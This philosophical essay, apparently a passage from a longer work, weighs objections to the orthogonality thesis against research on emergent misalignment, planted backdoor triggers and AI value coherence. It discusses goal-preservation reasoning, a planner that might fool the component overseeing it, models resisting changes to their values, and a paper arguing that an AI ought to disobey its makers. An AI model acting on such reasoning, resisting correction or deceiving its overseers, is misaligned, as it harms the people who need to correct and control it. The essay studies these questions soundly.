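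Σ 2^−ℓ(q) × R(q, a),

where R(q, a) is the total reward that would follow from a if q were true, and Σ means adding up over all the remaining programs. The formula works in the same way whatever the reward is for. Armstrong points out that one can plug in a reward for any goal that one can measure.

An enactivist can agree with all of this, because the relevance argument is about agents that can't search through everything, and AIXI can. But no computer could run AIXI. The cut-down version, AIXI-tl, considers only programs up to a chosen length and runs each for a limited time. Even with a length limit of 1,000 bits, there are more than 10^301 such programs, far more than any computer could get through.

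Still, if a mind without limits, such as AIXI, could have any goal, then whatever ties intelligence to particular concerns must come from a mind's limits, not from prediction and planning themselves.

Armstrong knows that AIXI is impractical and uses it as a step in his argument. Suppose a super-agent like AIXI, whose goal is to make paperclips, tries to design the machine that would make the most paperclips in our universe. With unlimited resources, it would find the best design. That design would be possible whether or not anyone found it, so it doesn't matter that the designer is impossible.

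This assumes that the best possible design is a good one. If the relevance argument ruled out competent paperclip maximisers, the super-agent would search every design and find only poor ones. But the story still shows how much a critic has to claim. According to Armstrong, anyone who says that no efficient real-world agent could have a given goal must also say that no training or evolution could produce one, that a human society with huge resources couldn't design one in a million years, and that a whole society determined to achieve the goal would fail. He rightly finds the last claim especially hard to believe. If a powerful being threatened to destroy us unless we made enough paperclips, we would surely become fairly good at making them.

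The people in that society would be living creatures with their own concerns. The example therefore counts against any constitutive objection that relies on paperclips being the wrong kind of goal for a capable agent. It is compatible with the weaker claim that capable agents must care about their own survival.

Another of Armstrong's designs even makes use of that weaker claim. A person threatened with death will work hard at almost anything, and the threat doesn't make them less intelligent. Armstrong proposes building a machine that contains both the one making the threat and the one threatened. The first component, which can be quite stupid, measures progress towards a goal and erases the second if there isn't enough. The second is a capable planner that wants above all to survive. If every capable mind must care about its survival, designers could use that concern to make it pursue any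 goal they could measure.

An enactivist may say that such a machine doesn't really have paperclips as its goal, since its capable part aims only to survive. Armstrong uses a looser test, under which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. That test is enough for predicting what the machine will do. A more serious problem is that a clever planner might find it easier to fool the component with the gun than to obey it. Armstrong offers the design for machines of about human ability, for which this is less of a worry.

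For more intelligent machines, he imagines an "oracle", a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the world. A much simpler machine could keep asking it which action would lead to the most paperclips, and together they would be a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. To reject this argument, a critic has to claim either that such an oracle is impossible or that it would no longer be able to make predictions if someone used it to pursue the wrong goal.

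None of this is a problem for a Kantian, who already grants that irrational agents exist and can be very effective. It is a problem for a realist who thinks that any sufficiently intelligent agent would find the moral truth and act on it. *Against Coercion* (2026) comes close to this view. It predicts that if moral realism is true, an AI that is a genuine moral agent will adopt the objective values whether or not its designers want it to. Designers who wanted paperclips and knew of this danger would try every method they could to keep their machine's goal from changing. For the realist to be right, all of those methods would have to fail, including the simplest, which is to build a superb planner that isn't a genuine moral agent.

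### No motive to change

The finality argument, which Totschnig rejects, rests on an idea Bostrom calls "goal-content integrity". An agent has a reason to keep its final goals because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. Suppose a machine can make a million paperclips a year for ten years, and someone offers to turn it into a protector of ecosystems after the first year. The machine judges the offer by its current goal. Refusing leads to 10 million paperclips and accepting leads to 1 million, so it refuses.

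In some cases, however, an agent's existing goals give it a reason to change them. An agent whose partners can inspect its goals might make keeping its promises a final goal so that they would trust it. Another might discard part of a complicated goal if storing that part took more resources than it was ever likely to be worth. A third might already want to become more compassionate.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that means-ends reasoning requires an agent to keep its goals. A critic retells one of their examples in the paper's online discussion. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it, so she paints on the first day and stops on the second, when she no longer wants the wall to be blue. She therefore never seems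 to have a goal while failing to take the means to it. The critic replies that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that her decision will prevent it.

Who is right depends on what exactly Marian wants. Another reader in the discussion expresses the difference in symbols. Let V₀ stand for the values an agent has now, Vₜ for the values it will have at a later time t, and sₜ for the state of the world at that time. The agent might try to maximise either

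V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + V₀(s₃) + …

or

V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + V₃(s₃) + …

An agent with the upper formula protects its goals, while one with the lower formula would, if it could, give itself goals that were very easy to satisfy. The standard paperclip maximiser follows the upper formula, since it wants paperclips to exist whatever it later comes to want. The timing problem is a good reason to doubt that every possible agent would guard its goals, but it doesn't affect the paperclip maximiser, which is the example people worry about.

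Goal-content integrity is an argument about an agent that already exists, has a certain goal and plans well. As an answer to a constitutive objection, it assumes what the objection disputes, that something with that goal could be so capable. As an answer to a rationalist, it makes a different assumption. The machine in the example judged the offer only by counting paperclips, but a rationalist thinks it might also consider whether there was good reason to have its goal. Southan and colleagues call this ends-rationality, as opposed to means-rationality, and an ends-rational agent could obviously change its goals. So the reply works against this kind of rationalist only if such reasons don't move the machine, which is why Häggström has admitted to some circularity in his version. The reply doesn't refute the Kantian's more modest claim that keeping the goal would be irrational, since people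 often keep irrational goals.

*Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) observes that Bostrom's answers to critics appeal to stable, overwhelming final goals, and that he needs only the possibility of a machine with such goals. Strictly, his thesis requires even less, since a machine that combined superb planning with a monstrous goal for a single afternoon would be an example of it. Goal-content integrity matters mainly for predicting whether a bad goal would last long enough to do harm.

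### Premises that rule out too little

Let C be the set of capable minds and D the set of minds whose goals would endanger people. To show that nothing belongs to both, a critic has to find a condition X that every capable mind meets and no dangerous mind meets:

C ⊆ X and X ∩ D = ∅.

Nearly everyone can accept that a capable mind has some way of ranking its options, but a dangerous mind has one too. Also requiring the mind to care about its own survival rules out hardly any more minds. Kantians have the same difficulty, because a dangerous planner can satisfy a thin account of agency, while a thick account includes conditions that a planner can fail to meet and still be capable.

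Both kinds of objection therefore share this weakness, but they fail in different ways when their supporters make X stronger. A constitutive objection is a claim about what minds can do, so one capable machine that doesn't meet X refutes it. A rationalist's X can be a correct account of what reason requires even if many capable machines don't meet it, just as a successful swindler doesn't refute Kant. The rationalist can keep the theory, but it no longer conflicts with the orthogonality thesis.

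| Reply | Constitutive objections | Rationalist objections |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is only skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning | Survive, because they are about that skill | Survive as claims about reason, but no longer contradict the thesis |
| AIXI could have any goal | Survive, because AIXI has no limits | Survive, because they allow for irrational agents |
| Physically possible agents could have almost any goal | In trouble if they exclude particular goals, safe if they require only a concern for survival | Survive, except for the claim that great intelligence guarantees good motives |
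| An agent has no motive to change its goal | Survive, because the reply assumes that the agent could exist | Survive as claims about reason; otherwise the reply assumes that reasons don't move the agent |
| Acceptable premises rule out few goals | Fail, and stronger premises look false of real systems | Fail, and stronger premises may be true without covering every capable mind |

Premises that are weak individually can sometimes rule out a great deal together. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, no method of combining voters' rankings can meet all of a handful of conditions that most people would accept separately. Similarly, the two kinds of objection might refute the orthogonality thesis in combination, even though each fails alone.

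### Combining the two

Korsgaard's work on animals suggests how they could fit together. In *The Sources of Normativity* she already described a living thing as something whose nature is to maintain itself, and an enactivist could have written the same. In her 2018 book *Fellow Creatures* she builds a Kantian argument on this idea, roughly as follows:

1. Things can be good or bad for an animal, because it works to keep itself going and is aware of how well or badly things are going for it.
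2. Human beings are animals that can ask whether to pursue what is good for them, and they generally conclude that they should.
3. In doing so, they treat their own good as worth pursuing just because it is the good of a creature for whom things can go well or badly.
4. Other animals are creatures of that kind too, so human beings must treat their good as worth pursuing as well.

For example, a nurse with a toothache thinks she has a reason to see a dentist. The reason is that her tooth hurts, not that she is a rational chooser, and a dog's tooth can hurt too.

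Each half of the combination supplies something the other lacks. Korsgaard's earlier argument had trouble with a machine that placed no value on itself and treated its own ability to choose as a tool. If enactivists are right, no capable machine could be like that. Enactivists had no argument from an agent's concern for itself to concern for others, and steps 3 and 4 provide one. If the combined argument worked, no capable mind that acted on its own conclusions would turn people into paperclips.

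An argument that combines the two objections has the weaknesses of both. It requires a capable machine to have a stake in its own existence, to ask whether that stake gives it reasons, and to accept that other creatures' stakes give it reasons too. If each of these had an even chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be one in eight.

Language models already do demanding work with nothing at stake, which counts against the requirement of a stake. Korsgaard's version of the requirement is stronger than the enactivists', because it requires awareness, and keeping a battery charged wouldn't be enough. A capable machine also doesn't have to ask whether its stake gives it reasons. A fox looks after itself well without wondering whether it ought to, and a machine might do the same with far greater skill. Finally, an egoist can agree that you have as much reason to see a dentist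 as he has, and still not see why your toothache should matter to him.

An agent could also accept the whole argument and, like the amoralist, do nothing about it. Hans Jonas, whose account of life inspired the enactivists, argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that a newborn baby, merely by breathing, obliges the people around it to look after it. He thought nobody could refute this obligation, but he admitted that people could resist it.

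Francisco Varela, who helped introduce autopoiesis, relied less on argument. In *Ethical Know-How* (1999) he treated goodness as a skill and drew on the ancient Chinese philosopher Mencius. Mencius thought that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm, and that people become good by extending such responses from clear cases to less clear ones. On this view, a machine wouldn't have to accept a Kantian proof to care about others. But it would need some feeling for others to begin with, and the effort to stay alive doesn't guarantee that, since octopuses are intelligent and fragile but often eat one another.

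The boldest combination makes good character part of the ability to see what is relevant. Sparks and Wright (2023), in *Human-Centered AI*, take this idea from Aristotle and suggest that designers of AI assistants should learn from it. A callous person, for example, may not notice that someone is grieving and needs comfort. Aristotle also held that nobody can deliberate well in the service of a bad end. Sparks and Wright compare this to geometry, where someone who wants to draw a square inside a circle must find steps that are themselves geometrical constructions. If a figure is geometrically impossible, no such steps exist.

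If all planning were like this, a machine with bad goals would plan badly, and the orthogonality thesis would be false in Bostrom's own sense of "intelligence". But one of their own examples suggests that someone with bad goals can still plan well. Ebenezer is so obsessed with money that he neglects his relationships and other interests. On the Aristotelian view he has the wrong end, but nothing in the example implies that he is bad at making money. Similarly, the callous person misses only what matters for comforting people, which may be irrelevant to anything he is trying to do. Aristotle himself had a separate word, usually translated as "cleverness", for the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set. He thought this ability praiseworthy when the goal is noble and mere villainy when it is base. It is very close to what Bostrom means by intelligence.

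A combined view also affects how people should treat machines. If a machine had a good of its own, Korsgaard's argument would require its makers to count that good as worth pursuing along with their own. They would then need a better reason than convenience to switch it off. *Against Coercion* takes a similar view, holding that AI can come to share our values naturally only if people fundamentally rethink the moral status of artificial agents.

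## What does each kind of objection predict about AI goals, and what has been observed?

A claim about what reason requires doesn't by itself imply a prediction about what agents will do. A doctor who says that her patients ought to exercise hasn't predicted that they will. She would need to add a premise about motivation, such as that patients who understand her advice tend to follow it. Kantians and moral realists need a similar premise before anyone can test their views on real machines. Enactivists don't need one because they already make claims about how minds work.

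Three systems show how the objections' predictions differ. The first is a language model that researchers have fine-tuned, or trained further, on a narrow harmful task, such as writing code with hidden security flaws. The second is a robot that must find its own energy and repair itself, or cease to exist. The third is a very capable model asked to reflect at length on its values.

### What each view leads us to expect

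Enactivists think a language model has nothing at stake, so they should expect the fine-tuned model to produce bad outputs without having any goals of its own. How badly it behaves should depend on how much a request resembles its training examples, and long reflection should lead it to produce more text but not to form settled values. But if the robot were truly precarious, it would have at least the goal of staying in existence.

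Heylighen agrees that a language model has no drive of its own and takes its goals from users' prompts, but he thinks it absorbs human values along with human knowledge. On his view, most of those values should survive training on a few thousand examples of bad code, because the model has learned from far more text than that. He would also expect reflection to bring out values that people recognise. He would expect the robot to protect itself only if something like natural selection had given it a drive to do so.

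Kantians and realists can add the premise that capable minds tend to act on the reasons or moral truths they recognise. They would then predict that minds lose bad goals as they become more rational. Fine-tuning would do less lasting damage to more capable models, a clever enough robot would limit its self-protection out of respect for others, and models that reflect would abandon bad goals whatever goals they started with.

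*Against Coercion* (November 2026) draws the bolder conclusion that an AI would have a moral obligation to disobey its makers if it discovered that their list of values conflicted with the objective ones. But the paper also says that free agents can recognise an obligation and break it, so we can predict disobedience only if we assume that the AI usually does its duty.

Disobedience would also be weak evidence that the AI had found the moral truth. An AI that refuses to deceive customers may have seen that deception is wrong, or it may be following its training, or expecting to sell more paperclips to customers who trust it. Better evidence would be a refusal based on a good moral reason that its trainers had never thought of and its training texts didn't contain.

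According to the orthogonality thesis, goals *can* follow training at any level of capability. The thesis doesn't imply that they will, so hardly any observation of real systems could refute it. Small-scale examples of goals following training are easy to find, such as the video-game systems Dung mentions that circle to collect points instead of playing the game as its designers intended. The stronger claim that intelligence carries no information about goals makes the testable prediction that more capable models have, on average, neither better nor worse goals than less capable ones.

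| View | Model fine-tuned on a harmful task | Self-maintaining robot | Model that reflects at length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enactivists | Bad outputs but no goals of its own | Wants to stay in existence | No settled values |
| Heylighen | Keeps most human values | Protects itself only if selection gave it a drive to | Values like those in its training texts |
| Kantians and realists, with a premise about motivation | Less lasting damage if it is more capable | Respects others once it is rational enough | Gives up bad goals, wherever it started |
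| Orthogonality thesis | Can turn bad at any capability | Can have almost any goal | Can keep the goals it started with |

The predictions differ most about reflection. If two models start with opposite values, Kantians and realists should expect reflection to bring them to agreement. Heylighen should expect this only if the models learned from similar texts, and a defender of orthogonality sees no reason why they must agree. Enactivists and defenders of orthogonality hardly disagree about the robot, since a machine that has the goal of surviving can also have the goal of making paperclips.

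### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues carried out the best-known experiment on harmful fine-tuning. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For instance, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for getting rid of humanity. A version trained on secure code didn't do this. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

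The size of the effect depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had picked afterwards as interesting, but 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Fine-tuning on data other than code can also produce this effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Wrong advice on each subject made the model broadly misaligned, more so than insecure code did. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), fine-tuning on insecure code lowered alignment scores in all four models tested, the largest of which has 397 billion parameters.

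These results are awkward for Heylighen, because a small amount of training in one subject did affect a model's apparent values in others. Still, most answers to the 48 questions remained acceptable, and later work suggests that the damage depends on how similar a prompt is to the fine-tuning data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) took 822 ordinary chat prompts and measured how close each one was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation. The fine-tuned model tended to give worse answers to closer prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average correlation between distance and badness was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect relationship. They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, so the correlation may well be weaker for individual prompts.

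The form of the examples mattered too. When Li and colleagues rewrote the same content in another format, for example turning medical advice into code, the effect fell by 52.5% on average. They conclude that the model generalised from its data in the usual way, rather than taking on an evil persona as some researchers had suggested. This is close to what enactivists should expect, since a model with a new goal of harming people would presumably pursue it whether or not the conversation resembled its training examples. Bad advice can still harm users even if it serves no goal.

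### Are more capable models harder to corrupt?

Schreiber and Goldstein tested the rationalist prediction more directly, though that wasn't their aim. They fine-tuned 12 open models, some with about 4 billion parameters and the largest with 671 billion, on both secure and insecure code. They had each model complete 240 sentences, one of which began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, the largest model described ending the friendship, but after training on insecure code, it described threatening the person with a gun.

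Only two of the 12 models showed the effect in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. The correlation between size and severity was 0.67. The models that behaved best at the start deteriorated most. If greater capability protected good values, we would expect the opposite.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relationship with size. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 sets of data and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. If r is how often a model showed a behaviour beforehand and r′ is how often it did so afterwards, its score is

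Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r).

A model that went from 10% to 40% would score 0.3 / 0.9, or about 0.33. The average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. But the largest model tested has 70 billion parameters, so these results don't cover the range in which Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent effects.

The two newest models in this comparison were the least affected, which a rationalist might find encouraging, although Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design and the fine-tuning method left much of it unchanged. The other, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.079 overall but 0.425 for deception. Domingues and colleagues also tested general ability, and Llama-3.3-70B lost only 1.7 percentage points of capability while scoring 0.306 for misalignment. This counts against Railton's suggestion that ethical and general abilities are hard to separate.

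*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) describes another experiment, which repeatedly trained models on their own answers with a fixed cue, the word "Excellent", added. Among six models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, compliance with harmful requests increased more in the larger models. This was partly because small models complied more to begin with, and partly because large models respond more strongly to their prompts, so the cue influenced them more.

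Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, suggests that "alignment" may be too broad a word for any of these questions. He models the effort needed to keep a model of capability N up to a fixed standard of safety as

B = a × N^α.

In a small pilot study, he found that α was 0.48 for models' self-reported dispositions, so making N ten times as large requires only about three times the effort (10^0.48 ≈ 3). For truthfulness α was −0.05, so the effort hardly changed. For flattery it was 0.89, too close to 1 for him to decide whether scale helped. He also planted a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, and at four of five model sizes the trigger survived safety training by people who didn't know what it was. On this evidence, greater capability makes some good behaviour easier to achieve but doesn't give general protection against bad behaviour.

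A Kantian can object that fine-tuning changes a model without offering it reasons. Hypnotising a philosopher into behaving badly wouldn't refute her views on ethics. This is a fair reply, but it implies that a corrupted model should improve if it has a chance to think. James Chua and colleagues found in 2025 that emergent misalignment also occurs in reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, a model with 32 billion parameters was misaligned about 42% of the time after training on bad medical advice, compared with at most 9% for one with 8 billion. However, the Kantian prediction is about models that think about their own values, which isn't the same as thinking about a question.

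### Does good training spread as easily?

If narrow training in bad behaviour can spread, narrow training in good behaviour might too. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues tested this on older versions of Anthropic's model Claude. When they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice about a dilemma is quite different from being in one. Models also behaved better after training on stories about AIs that behave well, and on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but made no difference in separate audits.

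This is the most encouraging result for anyone who thinks that AI systems respond to reasons. A model trained to explain what people should do behaved better in new situations than one trained only on the right responses. But Anthropic's researchers chose which reasons to teach. Perhaps the explanations helped because they carry more information than examples do. In that case, training a model equally thoroughly on reasons for cruelty might generalize just as well.

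Good behaviour learned in training can also fail to generalise, as happened with the training on cases like those in the test. If capable minds were especially drawn to goodness, we might expect good behaviour to generalise further than bad behaviour. Nothing here suggests that it does, but nobody has compared the two under the same conditions, and researchers are more likely to publish a case of bad behaviour that generalises surprisingly far.

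### Do values become more coherent and more alike?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied what models prefer when nobody has tried to corrupt them. They described 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and had 23 models choose repeatedly between pairs of them. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent choices. The probability that a model prefers x to y is

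P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If x has a utility of 2, y has a utility of 1 and each variance is 0.25, the model should choose x about 92% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest models, circular preferences, which would let a trader run a money pump, fell below 1% of sampled cases. More capable models also had more similar utilities. Some of these shared values are appealing, such as a growing dislike of gaining power by coercion, but others are not. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

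Larger models were also less willing to have their values changed. They gave low ratings to futures in which their strongest preferences were reversed. The finality argument would lead us to expect this of agents with goals, though Mazeika and colleagues note that the result doesn't show present models resisting such changes.

Other researchers doubt that these choices reveal stable values. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) collected 1.2 million choices from five models, which were told that they were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad ordering of outcomes stayed the same across these settings, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another typically changed by a factor of 2.47. A model that would exchange ten lives for one in a neutral setting might exchange about four, or about 25, in another. In a related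 test on countries, the most capable model was the most sensitive to context and the smallest was the least, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that fixed values form as models grow.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a stricter test of coherence. If a model would rather save a wetland than receive a painting, it should still prefer the wetland when the wetland is more valuable. They wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A model passed a comparison only if it never became less likely to choose the outcome as it improved.

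| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Size didn't reliably help, since the middle model did best in both columns, but reasoning helped all three models. The reasoning result is the nearest thing to evidence about the model that reflects on its values, and it supports Taylor's view that better thinking removes inconsistencies. It doesn't support the Kantian prediction, because the test measures whether preferences are consistent, not whether they are good, and a paperclip maximiser would pass every comparison on a ladder of increasingly large heaps of paperclips.

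Stated preferences may also have little influence on what models do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested seven models and found that a single ranking predicted 94.4% of choices that hadn't been used to construct it, but also reported a gap between those rankings and the models' behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues had found more agreement between the two. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models they tested chose the option they ranked highest more than 60% of the time.

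An enactivist can reasonably take the sensitivity to context as a sign that nothing in the model keeps its preferences stable. Heylighen can point to the broad ordering of preferences, which persists and looks similar across models. Neither result shows what a system with stable goals would want, because we don't yet know whether these models have such goals.

### Machines that look after themselves

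There is almost no evidence about the robot, because nobody has built a capable machine that maintains itself in the way enactivists have in mind. Researchers have little to study apart from simple simulations of agents with bodily needs.

In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Hossaini (2025) warns against building machines with the kind of agency that bacteria have, which he thinks are a nearer danger than superintelligence. In his account, which he takes from systems biology, an autonomous agent reproduces, captures energy from its surroundings and uses it to keep itself going. Such machines could spread like an invasive species even with very low intelligence. He recommends that engineers agree not to let machines harvest energy directly from the environment, and that somebody monitor energy use across computer networks for signs of such an agent.

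His examples support only part of this. A simple robot from 1998 learned to avoid obstacles because its limited body and senses made the problem easier. This shows that some useful behaviour requires little intelligence, but the robot didn't reproduce or acquire aims its designers hadn't given it. Still, as his warning suggests, enactivists and defenders of orthogonality can agree that a machine could be dangerous because of what it wants, or what it is built to keep doing, well before it is clever enough for anyone to expect it to reason about morality.

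### Would competition choose the goals?

Hossaini's machines would spread because those good at spreading would leave more copies. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* applies the same idea to far more intelligent agents and predicts that selection will favor those that value intelligence for its own sake.

The argument depends on small costs that accumulate. Besides translating its goal into each new physics, a paperclip maximiser has to resist changes to itself that would make it more adaptable but less devoted. Suppose this reduces its growth from 10% a year to 9%. A rival that started with the same resources would have

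(1.10 / 1.09)^100 ≈ 2.5

times as much after a century, and more than 9,000 times as much after a thousand years.

The author cites human history as support. Evolution gave people an urge to explore the next valley, and that urge later led their descendants to map the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. Goals seem to broaden when they are joined to a powerful intelligence. This is a good reason to doubt that a learning system would keep its original goal unchanged, but a weaker reason to expect intelligence to become the goal, since people also broadened their urges into opera, football and religion.

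One reader of the essay gave the example of ants, which are very successful without being clever. Small agents that copy themselves using few resources and adopt useful tricks from one another might outcompete a few brilliant ones. The author answered that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and that we could change their environment beyond their ability to adapt whenever we liked. That is true of ants, but selection favours whatever spreads, and intelligence is only one way of spreading. People have long tried to get rid of harmful bacteria, with mixed success.

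Unusually, the author lists observations that would count against the argument, including capable models that keep the literal targets of their training when their picture of the world changes, self-modifying systems that protect the goals they inherit, and narrow-minded agents that regularly beat agents devoted to intelligence. Present evidence doesn't settle any of these. In emergent misalignment, training can have effects well beyond its literal target, but they tend towards bad advice and violence rather than a love of intelligence. Present models also don't compete in the way the argument requires, because companies decide which ones to keep, mainly by whether they are useful and customers like them.

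Selection might also favour cooperation. *Against Coercion* compares moral rules to the streamlined bodies of sharks and dolphins, which evolved separately but are similar because both animals have to move through water. Any species that lives in groups probably needs a rule against killing members of the group. But such a rule protects humans from AIs only if the AIs count humans as members or need them.

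The paper replies that an AI might still care about people even when it no longer needs them. Someone who loves babies would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to them, even if she were rewarded for taking it. This is plausible, but the same reasoning would lead a paperclip maximiser to keep valuing paperclips, so it gives us hope only for machines that already have good values.

### Four reasons why models might agree

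Suppose capable models do come to share many values. There are four possible explanations, which correspond to the reasons pupils might all give the same answer in an exam. The pupils may have used the same textbook or had the same teacher, the school may have expelled everyone who answered differently, or the answer may be correct and they worked it out.

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the convergence in values they found arose mainly because large models learn from much of the same text. That would also explain why the models share some values that hardly anybody would defend, since a model can pick up patterns that no single writer intended.

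Deliberate training probably explains much of the politeness and caution that models share, since companies have similar ideas about how an assistant should behave and reward their models accordingly. It can also explain differences between models, because companies don't all train for the same things or succeed equally well.

Selection removes some AI systems and keeps others. At present, companies do this by withdrawing unpopular models and building on successful ones. In future, selection might happen through open competition among agents, which is the case *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* addresses.

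Only the remaining explanation, that models agree because they have recognised good reasons, would support a Kantian or a realist. Agreement by itself doesn't favour this explanation over the others, and disagreement wouldn't refute it, since some models might fail to recognise those reasons.

### A test that would separate them

To find out which explanation is right, researchers would have to vary the text, the training and the competition separately, then see whether reasoning removed the differences. No published experiment comes close to doing this.

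The researchers would prepare two large collections of text with the same science, history and practical knowledge. One would be ordinary human writing. In the other, they would change the values throughout, so that the people described cared more about counting grains of sand than about relieving pain. They would leave explicit moral philosophy out of both collections so that a model couldn't just repeat someone else's argument.

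They would train models of several sizes on each collection, then reward half the models in each group for kindness and half for devotion to sand. Some models from every group would then compete for computing power over many generations, with the winners supplying the next generation, while the rest would not compete. Finally, each model would have a long time to examine its values and revise them if it saw reason to.

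If shared text explains why models agree, their values should differ widely between the two collections of text but little within each. If deliberate training explains it, the models' values should match what they were rewarded for, whichever text they were trained on. If selection explains it, values should become more alike only among the models that competed. If reasons explain it, the average difference in values between groups should shrink as the models reflect, and shrink most for the most capable models. Their values should also move towards caring about pain, rather than towards a midpoint between the groups.

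The questions would have to avoid hinting at the desired answer, because models often give people the answers they seem to want. Since stated preferences can differ from behaviour, the researchers should also give the models tasks in which acting on a value means giving something up. Some of those tasks should look like ordinary work, because models sometimes behave differently when there are signs that someone is watching.

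The researchers could also test the realists' comparison between moral and mathematical knowledge by adding the same few mathematical mistakes, such as a false theorem, to both collections. A capable model should be able to find these mistakes by reasoning, even though every text endorsed them. If the models corrected the mathematics and also stopped caring about sand, that would be the best evidence so far that reason can change a machine's ends. If they corrected the mathematics but still cared about sand, the comparison would look much weaker.

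An easier experiment could build on *Teaching Claude Why*. Researchers could teach one model good reasons for kindness and another equally well-written reasons for something pointless, then measure how far each set of values spread. If kindness spread further, the result would be hard to interpret, because ordinary models have already read a vast amount of text that favours kindness. Equal spread would be more informative, because it would suggest that explanations spread whatever values they recommend.

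Even the full experiment would test the views unequally. A single highly capable model would refute the claim that great intelligence guarantees good goals if it found the false theorem, examined its devotion to sand just as carefully, and remained devoted to sand. If every model gave up sand, the orthogonality thesis would survive, because a model of some other design might still have kept that goal. But anyone who relied on the thesis to predict what people are likely to build would have to reconsider those predictions.
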